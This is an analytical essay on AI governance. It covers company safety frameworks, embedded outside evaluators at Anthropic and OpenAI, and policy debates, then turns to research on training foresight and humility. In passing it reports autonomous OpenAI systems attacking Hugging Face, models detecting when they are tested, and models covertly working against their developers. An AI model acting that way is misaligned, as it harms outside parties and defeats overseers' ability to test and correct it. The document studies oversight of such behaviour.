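A safety framework is a company's written promise to take specified precautions once its models reach specified capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological or similar weapons.

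Frameworks provide a trigger that people agree on in advance, which Neustadt and Fineberg found missing in the swine flu campaign. Their weakness is that the company writes the trigger, measures whether it has been met, and can rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to halt training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It promised regular risk reports and outside reviews instead.

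Anthropic's argument may well be correct, but the old promise mattered most when keeping it would mean falling behind a rival, and the company dropped it as that situation became more likely. The revised policy is easier to check but constrains the company less.

The outside reviews have been useful. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public text in ways that an updated review would cover. The August report was harder to assess. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed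 two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that describing 1.97 as "roughly two" would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

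The measurement is too imprecise to support a sharp threshold. METR's later analysis used a composite of many benchmarks to compare how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Changing only the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A company that wants to act early should set its threshold well below the level it fears, or act when it can no longer rule out having reached that level, as Anthropic did with weapons in 2025.

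### Assessors inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Outside testers had usually examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only its developer's staff are using it, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

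Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading company should let outside evaluators work among its staff, as bank supervisors sometimes do. He committed Anthropic to it at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" a few days later. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators see the confidential information and report their conclusions.

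OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo Research is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar faults. METR has agreed to look for misbehaviour in a large training run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training. The terms differ a good deal:

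| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access and company equipment | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
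| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot does not provide employee-level access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will list the requests that the company refuses. It will give its full report, including its findings on unreleased models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not see those findings.

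Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees, Von Arx said, "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody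 forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

In METR's early work at Anthropic, from August to October, the company gave it unreleased test scores and training measurements and let it interview researchers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, agreed with many of the conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

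In 1924 Ethyl gained the right to approve what the US Bureau of Mines published about leaded petrol. METR has much more independence than the Bureau had, though readers still have to trust its judgment. It controls its conclusions, and it can tell readers that evidence is missing and whether that matters. It also published a finding that Anthropic might not have liked, that the company may have crossed its own threshold.

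*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. More importantly, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. This is a fair objection to calling METR a regulator, but a weaker objection to giving it access. In 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities, which the company could then fix.

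Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, has a different worry. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. She wants investigators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that rival companies can copy what works, scientists with nothing to gain from speed can join in, and readers can spot an evaluator who is too friendly.

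Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training that autumn to improve safety. This is the best sign so far that companies can stay cautious when it puts them at some disadvantage. Outsiders cannot tell how large the disadvantage was, though, and the assessors have not yet had to tell a company to stop something it badly wanted to do.

### Huang's case for engineering

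Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks much of this alarm is misplaced. He explained his view in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* on 23 September 2026, which 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese in *黄仁勋最新访谈*. He accepts that AI can fail but treats the failures as ordinary engineering problems. He thinks developers should run systems in isolation, verify and monitor them, and not ship unsafe products, and that a laboratory that cannot control its own AI should close. Huang said that 80 per cent of Nvidia's work goes into verification, and that AI companies should move resources from making models more capable to checking them. He also wants the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

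These demands are stricter than most people associate with Huang, whose shorter remarks that month got more attention. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports his view that predictions of extinction within a few years are irresponsible and unscientific. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he put the chance at zero and suggested that AI leaders who spread such fears must have "ulterior reasons". Huang thinks the warnings frighten the public and distract from problems that engineers can work on. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that weeks earlier Huang had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control.

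Huang has a point about numerical estimates of the risk. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. No forecasting record supports that figure, but none supports an estimate of zero either, and regulators would not license a new reactor on an engineer's claim that it had no chance of failing.

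His comparison with chips has a more serious problem. Nvidia's engineers can verify a chip because they know what each circuit should compute and can test whether it does. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a model that holds conversations and acts on its own, and if Cotra is right, nobody has reliable tests for the failure that matters most. Klein asked Huang what happens if a laboratory cannot tell whether its own system is safe. Huang's rule is that an unsafe product should stay off the market, and Kehoe made a similar promise about leaded petrol in 1925. The rule is a good one, but it leaves open who bears the burden of proof when nobody knows whether a product is safe.

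Huang has a possible ulterior motive for wanting AI companies to keep building, because he sells them chips. But everyone prominent in this argument has something to gain, so motives are little help in judging who is right.

### Amodei's case for building under safeguards

Amodei agrees that the danger is serious but builds the technology anyway. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a tree who needs a day to say hello. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies should avoid helping authoritarian governments develop AI, and that China's shortage of advanced chips made the next several years critical. He also wanted "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", with great caution about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By September he was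 calling on the whole industry to slow down.

His case depends on two claims. The first is that if careful companies stop, careless ones or hostile states will build the same systems. The second is that being at the frontier gives a careful company influence over how others behave. The spread of frameworks and embedded assessors from Anthropic to its rivals supports the second claim. The first is less convincing because every competitor can make it. American scientists thought the same about Germany during the war and were wrong.

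Lawfare praises Amodei for insisting that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger", and urges legislators to match his humility. This is a good standard, and biologists came close to following it after Asilomar, but it is harder to meet for a company that redacts most of its best evidence.

### Resignations, Bengio and the bills in Congress

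Some employees no longer accepted the argument for staying at the companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

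On 8 October Bengio published a post titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". The case for leaving is that careful employees lend a company their reputation and skill, and that resignations attract more notice than internal memos. Public attention to AI risk did surge after Coxon left.

The atomic bomb is one close parallel. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. His departure did not slow the project, and the scientists who stayed and signed Szilard's petition did not stop the bombing of Japan. But leaving freed Rotblat to campaign against nuclear weapons, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

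Leaving an AI company has a new drawback in 2026, because embedded assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look. If everyone who worries about safety follows Bengio's advice and leaves, the assessors will be able to interview only employees who don't share that worry.

Others want Congress to decide. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Reason* in November, the bill would outlaw AI systems far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Supporters of a ban argue, much as the mirror life scientists do, that people can lift a ban but might never regain control of a superintelligence. A ban would also bind companies when complying goes against their interests, which no company framework has been shown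 to do.

Pausing advanced AI is harder to justify than giving up mirror bacteria, because it would disrupt products with more than a billion users and research that depends on them, while giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice almost nothing that anyone now has. This disruption makes *C* large, so the rule *pA* > *C* requires a correspondingly high probability of disaster or large loss. People who put the probability of extinction at 10 per cent will think a pause easily justified, and Huang will not. *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise some of today's systems, an example of Parson's point that a law aimed at a named technology can miss the harm it is meant to prevent.

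Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, would override some state laws, and would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. That last provision would put the burden of proof on those warning of harm, as was the case with leaded petrol. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

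### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

People cite precedents in all these arguments, most often nuclear weapons. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found 43 and sorted them into four areas.

The first group of studies covers the early years of a technology. One lesson from Ord's study, which is in this group, is that developers should not put off safety research until powerful AI is close and rely on secrecy to keep rivals behind. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, so a secret lead would probably be short. A second group deals with strategy. Stafford and colleagues modelled a race between AI developers and found that investing in safety can raise overall risk, because it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner. They also found that closely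 matched rivals are especially dangerous.

The third group is about treaties and agencies. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most who looked closely doubted that the agency could be copied. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software changes quickly and is easy to hide. Baker argued that verification might still be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. The fourth group is about domestic safety law. Reactor operators must show that the risk is below a set limit, and some authors want AI developers to do the same.

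Writers who compared AI with nuclear technology generally agreed that both began with scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also agreed that, unlike nuclear technology, AI is a general-purpose technology led by private companies, that it moves faster, and that no event has united opinion about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

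Hatz mainly argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows mistakes to avoid, such as a treaty that locks in one country's lead. It also aids imagination by widening the range of proposals that people will take seriously. Because governments have debated handing all the world's uranium to an international agency, handing over the most advanced chips sounds less absurd.

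She argues persuasively that an analogy can teach something even where it fits poorly. But if the analogy is useful both where it fits and where it fails, nothing could count against its usefulness. Her sample also favors the analogy, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations. People who looked at that history and found nothing worth borrowing were unlikely to write such a work. The review shows how researchers use the analogy, but not whether another precedent would have served them better.

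### Gibbons's criticism and a rival precedent

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries about how comparing AI to the Manhattan Project affects policy. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts making the comparison have neglected who gives the orders, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

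On the first, she finds the analogy partly helpful. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model, so both bear enormous responsibility. But a missile does harm directly, within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when some of its users misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Restraining the head of an AI company therefore deals with only part of the problem, and the rest depends on what users can do with the model.

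The Manhattan Project framing has another fault. People who invoke it usually mean an urgent, well-funded national effort, but for most of its duration the original project was racing against Germany, which had already dropped out. Anyone who proposes a second one should also propose finding out what the other side is doing.

In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lilian Coral argued that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is counterproductive, and that the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, shows how to direct a revolutionary technology towards public benefit. Public funders and laboratories in six countries ran most of that project between 1990 and 2003. In 1996 they agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within about 24 hours, so that no participant could hoard them. The American funders also set aside a few per cent of their budget for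 research on ethical, legal and social questions.

This is an attractive precedent for sharing the benefits of AI, and for Cotra's wish that companies would publish what they know about risk. It is a weaker precedent for controlling danger. Publishing a capable model gives its abilities to everyone, including people who mean harm, whereas a DNA sequence does nothing by itself. Governments funded the genome project and could attach conditions to the money, but AI companies raise their own. Even the genome project turned into a race in 1998, when the private company Celera set out to finish first. The public laboratories sped up and kept releasing their data. Celera's entry probably did little harm, because finishing a sequence early doesn't put anyone in danger.

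Huang prefers a third comparison, telling Klein that AI is a new industrial revolution and likening it to electricity. The comparison captures how widely people will use AI, and it makes a single agency owning all AI seem as strange as one owning all electric motors. It also makes AI's dangers seem manageable with safeguards like fuses and building codes.

### What carries over to AI

Parts of several precedents fit AI. Governments can track chips, as they can uranium, because chips are physical objects that few suppliers can make. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can download it and run copies on much more modest hardware than it took to train it, a problem that uranium controls never faced. Huang says that 80 per cent of American start-ups already use open models from China.

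The CFC treaty also depended on a small number of producers, and there are even fewer leading AI developers. But the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while an AI company that gives up its most capable model has nothing comparable to offer its customers. An agreement would therefore have to make restraint acceptable to AI companies in some other way, probably by binding every competitor at once.

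The lesson from earlier cases that applies best to AI is the value of independent measurement. Lead stayed in petrol for decades partly because industry paid for the research, while a public body discovered the ozone hole through readings it was taking for its own reasons. AI companies own the models, the training records and most of the tests. Embedded assessors are a start, but a public body with a legal right to inspect, and the freedom to publish without the company's permission, would be better.

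The pace of earlier governance is the hardest part to apply to AI. The Montreal Protocol required experts to review the evidence at least every four years, which was often enough for gases that take decades to do their damage. According to Amodei in June 2026, AI models had gone in four years from barely managing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies.

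## Whether foresight, humility and imagination can be taught

AI changes faster than laws and treaties, so a lot depends on the judgment of the people already in charge. Training them, if it worked, would cost much less than setting up a new regulator. Psychologists have tested courses and exercises for all three dispositions, many of them in randomised experiments, and have had the most success with foresight. But they have rarely checked whether the training changed people's decisions at work.

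### Forty-five minutes on probability

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. Contestants estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi losing office before the end of the year. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. It also ran experiments on its own volunteers, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014).

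In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to receive no training, a 45-minute module on probability or a 45-minute module on scenarios. The probability module taught people to ask how often similar things had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The scenario module taught them to imagine more possible futures and map them with decision trees. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25.

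Both modules improved accuracy, but the one on probability helped more, so the project kept it for the second year. The table gives that year's average Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. The project used an older version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, where lower is still better. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

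| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams of top forecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training cut the error of people working alone by about 8 per cent. Over the four years of the tournament, the reduction ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, which is a good result for less than an hour of training. Joining a team helped more than training did, and people already in teams benefited from training only in the middle weeks.

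The teams in the bottom row contained the project's 60 best forecasters from the first year, roughly the top 2 per cent. In a question's first week, these superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last week. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that top forecasters kept up their performance two years running. If their first-year scores had been mostly luck, they should have slipped back towards the average in the second year.

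But the project chose these people for their scores, so the result combines their talent with whatever they gained from one another. It is mostly evidence that selecting good forecasters works. A ministry that wants better forecasts should probably train everyone for an hour, since that costs almost nothing, and then find out who forecasts well.

The volunteers were unusual. All of them had degrees and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to get in, and 83 per cent were men. They had no stake in the answers, and somebody else had written the questions. The tournament therefore didn't test whether people could think of the questions themselves, which an official dealing with a new technology has to do first. With the ozone layer, the hard part was asking what chlorine would do on cloud particles over Antarctica.

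### Forecasts that take decades to check

The questions in those two years stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* concludes that nobody can know how quickly the superforecasters' accuracy would have declined over longer periods, though the results are at least compatible with "fairly slowly".

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups to estimate the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning greater accuracy. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions and everyone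 else 0.057, so expertise helped. It made little difference on the border questions, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast on the border questions as forecasts looked further ahead.

This evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They answered quickly, 65 per cent of their answers were zero, and every case in which a new nuclear power did appear involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock had also picked subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Nobody had trained the forecasters, so although their results suggest that knowledge can help over 25 years on some questions, they don't show that a short course would.

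One part of long-range judgment is plain arithmetic, and anyone can learn it. If something has probability *f* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1 per cent annual risk comes to about 22 per cent over 25 years and 63 per cent over a century. People who average the yearly figures put the risk for the century at 1 per cent, and those who add them up put it at 100 per cent. An official who averages them could dismiss a danger that is more likely than not to occur within the lifetime of a child born today.

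Long-range disagreements have proved very hard to settle by argument. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither side materially changed the other's views. The superforecasters had earned that name on questions that were soon answered, where changing your mind is rewarded within weeks. On questions without answers, they kept their views, as the specialists did. Either group may have been right to do so.

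### Questionnaires about humility

Most experiments on humility concern what psychologists call intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. They usually measure it by asking people to rate themselves, for example on whether they question their opinions because those could be mistaken. Someone could score well on such a questionnaire without inviting checks on their decisions or keeping those decisions reversible.

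The most encouraging recent trial used an AI model to teach intellectual humility. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation with the model about intellectual humility or to one of similar length about something else. In the humility conversation, the model explained the idea, asked people to apply it to examples, and then asked them to make up situations in which it would help. Humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in this group, compared with 0.07 in the other. When 346 of the participants answered again two weeks later, the gap of 0.19 points had not shrunk.

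Results varied a lot around that average. About 14.5 per cent of the people in the humility conversation improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others, so the conversation made a clear difference to roughly one person in ten. Mahjabin and Baten think this challenges the common view that humility is a fixed trait. They may be right, but their participants described themselves on a questionnaire just after learning, at some length, how an intellectually humble person talks, and nobody checked whether they then behaved differently.

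*Demokratie braucht Bescheidenheit* (Knöchelmann, 2025) reports a German experiment that had the same problem and measured part of it. Knöchelmann and her colleagues compared five short trainings by randomly assigning about 1,500 people to one of them or to a comparison group, some of whom read about architecture. The training that worked best was a text explaining that people who admit gaps in their knowledge have better political conversations. Its readers became more willing to admit such gaps, but not more willing to talk to somebody who disagreed with them, which was the goal.

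Discussion doesn't reliably produce humility either, although many teachers assume it does. *Does Collaborative Dialogue Increase Intellectual Humility About Ethics and Politics?* tested this on 1,740 adolescents. Two studies compared pupils in an extracurricular discussion programme with their peers, and a third randomly assigned pupils to nearly an hour of respectful dialogue. Questionnaires, behavioural measures and analysis of the pupils' writing consistently showed no benefit. The Constructive Dialogue Institute summarises a study of 937 people in which participants had four weekly guided conversations with a stranger. Those who felt closer to their partner gained more humility, but this is a correlation, and people who are becoming more open may find strangers easier to like.

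Another popular method is to ask people to explain how a policy works, so that they notice how little they know. A well-known 2013 study reported that this made people's political views more moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* repeated the study's experiments with 1,054 people in total and did not find the key effects.

A few trials did change behaviour. *Motivating Open-Mindedness and Intellectual Humility in Adolescence* (2026) reports a trial with 392 high-school students, some of whom did a five-minute exercise that appealed to their own values and to aims beyond themselves. Those students then read more of the opposing side's case than the control group did. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in a randomised trial that prompts could lead people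 to write humbler posts about contentious topics. Reading an opponent's argument is a small but real step, while a humble post may show only that the writer has learned the style.

Experience alone does not always correct overconfidence, even when people get honest feedback. Chess is close to an ideal test of this, because each tournament player has a public rating calculated from past results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. On average, they believed they were 89 rating points better than their ratings showed. A player who really was 89 rating points stronger than an opponent would expect to score about 63 per cent in games between them. Regulators and executives get far less feedback, and it arrives years late.

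Humility can also harm the person who shows it. Knöchelmann notes that people expect more humility from women and people of colour than from men and white people, and judge them harshly when they don't show it. A pupil who admits ignorance may get a lower mark, while a teacher who does the same may put the class at ease. Knöchelmann wants researchers to study such effects before schools adopt humility training widely. Training junior officials calls for the same caution, because a minister could easily mistake their doubts for incompetence.

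### The premortem

The best-known exercise for imagining what could go wrong is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. A leader describes a plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

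The usual evidence for the premortem is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on what they called prospective hindsight. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight increased people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent. But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may have been bad.

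Later experiments measured more than the length of the list. Collins describes one from 2010 in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. In another, from 2016, 101 programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, based on a real project that had gone wrong in ways its managers missed. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that a panel of senior academics rated both creative and plausible, and more of the problems that had occurred in the real project. This is the best evidence that the method helps people notice risks they would otherwise overlook, though it comes from one scenario and perhaps 20 teams.

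Results outside the seminar room are mixed. *Improving Planning*, a thesis, reports that 52 US Army cadets working in teams committed fewer fouls on field exercises when they had planned with a premortem, and took no longer. In its other experiments, the premortem produced more reasons than imagining the worst case in one comparison and about as many in another. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to reproduce an earlier finding that students became more realistic about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly.

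People can also identify a problem and not act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project to build a video game. On average, each team listed 17.8 possible reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified it.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments, with similar results. The 2,345 participants were predicting basketball or American football results, pursuing a health goal or solving anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident and led them to blame the failure on luck, the weather and other things outside their control. They were no more likely than the comparison groups to do anything to improve their results. They were working alone on their own goals, so a team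 with a good leader might do better. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they greatly improved the identification of risks, but its reviewers were recommending a method they already used.

### Scenarios and imagined futures

In scenario planning, people prepare for several different futures instead of predicting one. Its most famous success was at Shell, whose planners described an oil shock before the 1973 one happened. That is weak evidence that the method works, because companies whose scenarios didn't help them had no reason to publicise them.

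The Good Judgment Project's scenario module is a fairer test, since the project assigned people to it at random. The module improved their accuracy, though it could easily have reduced it, because picturing an outcome in detail makes it feel more likely. But the module also warned people against predicting too much change, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from that warning. The forecasters also only had to choose between outcomes that the question already named.

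Backcasting means imagining a future that people want and working out how the world got there. In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute tried combining it with history at a workshop in Washington. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They received descriptions of two flourishing worlds in 2045, one with radically decentralised democracy and one where ordinary and AI-enhanced humans lived in harmony. In the morning, each group imagined it had written a bestseller about how its world came about, and a journalist interviewed the members as the book's authors. Over lunch they heard about earlier technologies, including the job losses of industrialisation and the monopolies of the late 19th century, and in the afternoon they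 revised their stories.

Lempert and colleagues think the history widened people's imagination and kept it realistic. They call the workshop a pilot and say future ones should include a formal evaluation. Comparing the morning with the afternoon would not isolate the effect of the history, because participants had received 30 pages of it in advance and had several more hours to think by the afternoon. The organisers deliberately left out disasters, so the exercise could not show whether history helps people anticipate harm. Participants discussed monopolies, more flexible regulation and international cooperation, all of which were already familiar ideas in 2024. The workshop report describes no decision that changed as a result.

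### Laboratories, a balloon and a conference

Other programmes have tried to change how people work while they are working, instead of training them beforehand. Erik Fisher, a social scientist at Arizona State University, runs one called Socio-Technical Integration Research. A social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks and repeatedly asks the researchers what they are deciding, what they are taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow. Since 2009, Fisher's colleagues have done this in more than 20 laboratories. They have reported changes in materials, safety practices and waste disposal, and sometimes in the direction of the research.

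These are actual decisions, which puts the programme ahead of most humility training. But they are mostly small, and the people who reported them had often asked the questions themselves. A laboratory that hosts a philosopher for three months is also likely to be more open to change than one that refuses.

A bigger decision changed in Britain, where the publicly funded SPICE project began in 2010 to study whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could reflect enough sunlight to cool the planet. Its engineers planned to fly a tethered balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump a little water up a hose. The water was harmless, but the test was a step towards a technology that could affect everyone, so the research council funding it set up a "stage gate", a review that the team had to pass before the flight.

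The reviewers met in June 2011 and were satisfied with the team's work on safety and compliance with regulations. They wanted more work on how the team explained the project, where the technology might lead and what the public thought of it. The council postponed the flight that September, while campaigners were calling for it to be cancelled. In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the project's leader, called off the flight. He cited the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application by people involved in the project. The modelling and laboratory work went ahead.

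The reviewers could delay the experiment because the council controlled the money and had decided in advance when to pause for review. The committee on leaded petrol had neither advantage in 1926. Watson's own doubts mattered too, since a more determined leader might have answered the reviewers' questions and flown the balloon. It is harder to say whether cancelling was right. If the water was the only danger, the cancellation was a false positive. But the critics were mainly worried about where the research would lead, and no balloon test could have settled that.

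In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried a lighter approach by requiring authors to include a statement on the broader effects of their work, good and bad. A year later it moved the subject into a longer checklist. Authors write such statements when the research is finished and the deadline is close, which is too late to choose a different project. Writing them might influence what authors choose to work on next, but that would be much harder to detect.

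Google's moral imagination workshops can reach engineers earlier, while they are still designing a product. Facilitators ask a team to examine the values behind its work and to argue from the position of people who might see things differently. Google staff reported in 2023 that they had run more than 50 workshops over two years. They present the method as a way to change the company's culture. Showing that it does would require comparing the products that workshop teams altered, delayed or dropped with those of similar teams that had no workshop, since participants' enthusiasm is not evidence of a changed culture.

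### From a trained person to a changed institution

The cadets who held premortems improved partly because they controlled their own plans and could fix a flaw before the exercise. An official who spots a flaw in a national programme needs permission, time and usually money from someone else's budget to fix it. Training might have helped in March 1976, when the experts advising on swine flu never compared their private estimates. An hour on probability would have taught them to write their estimates down, but it would not have given any of them the power to postpone the vaccinations.

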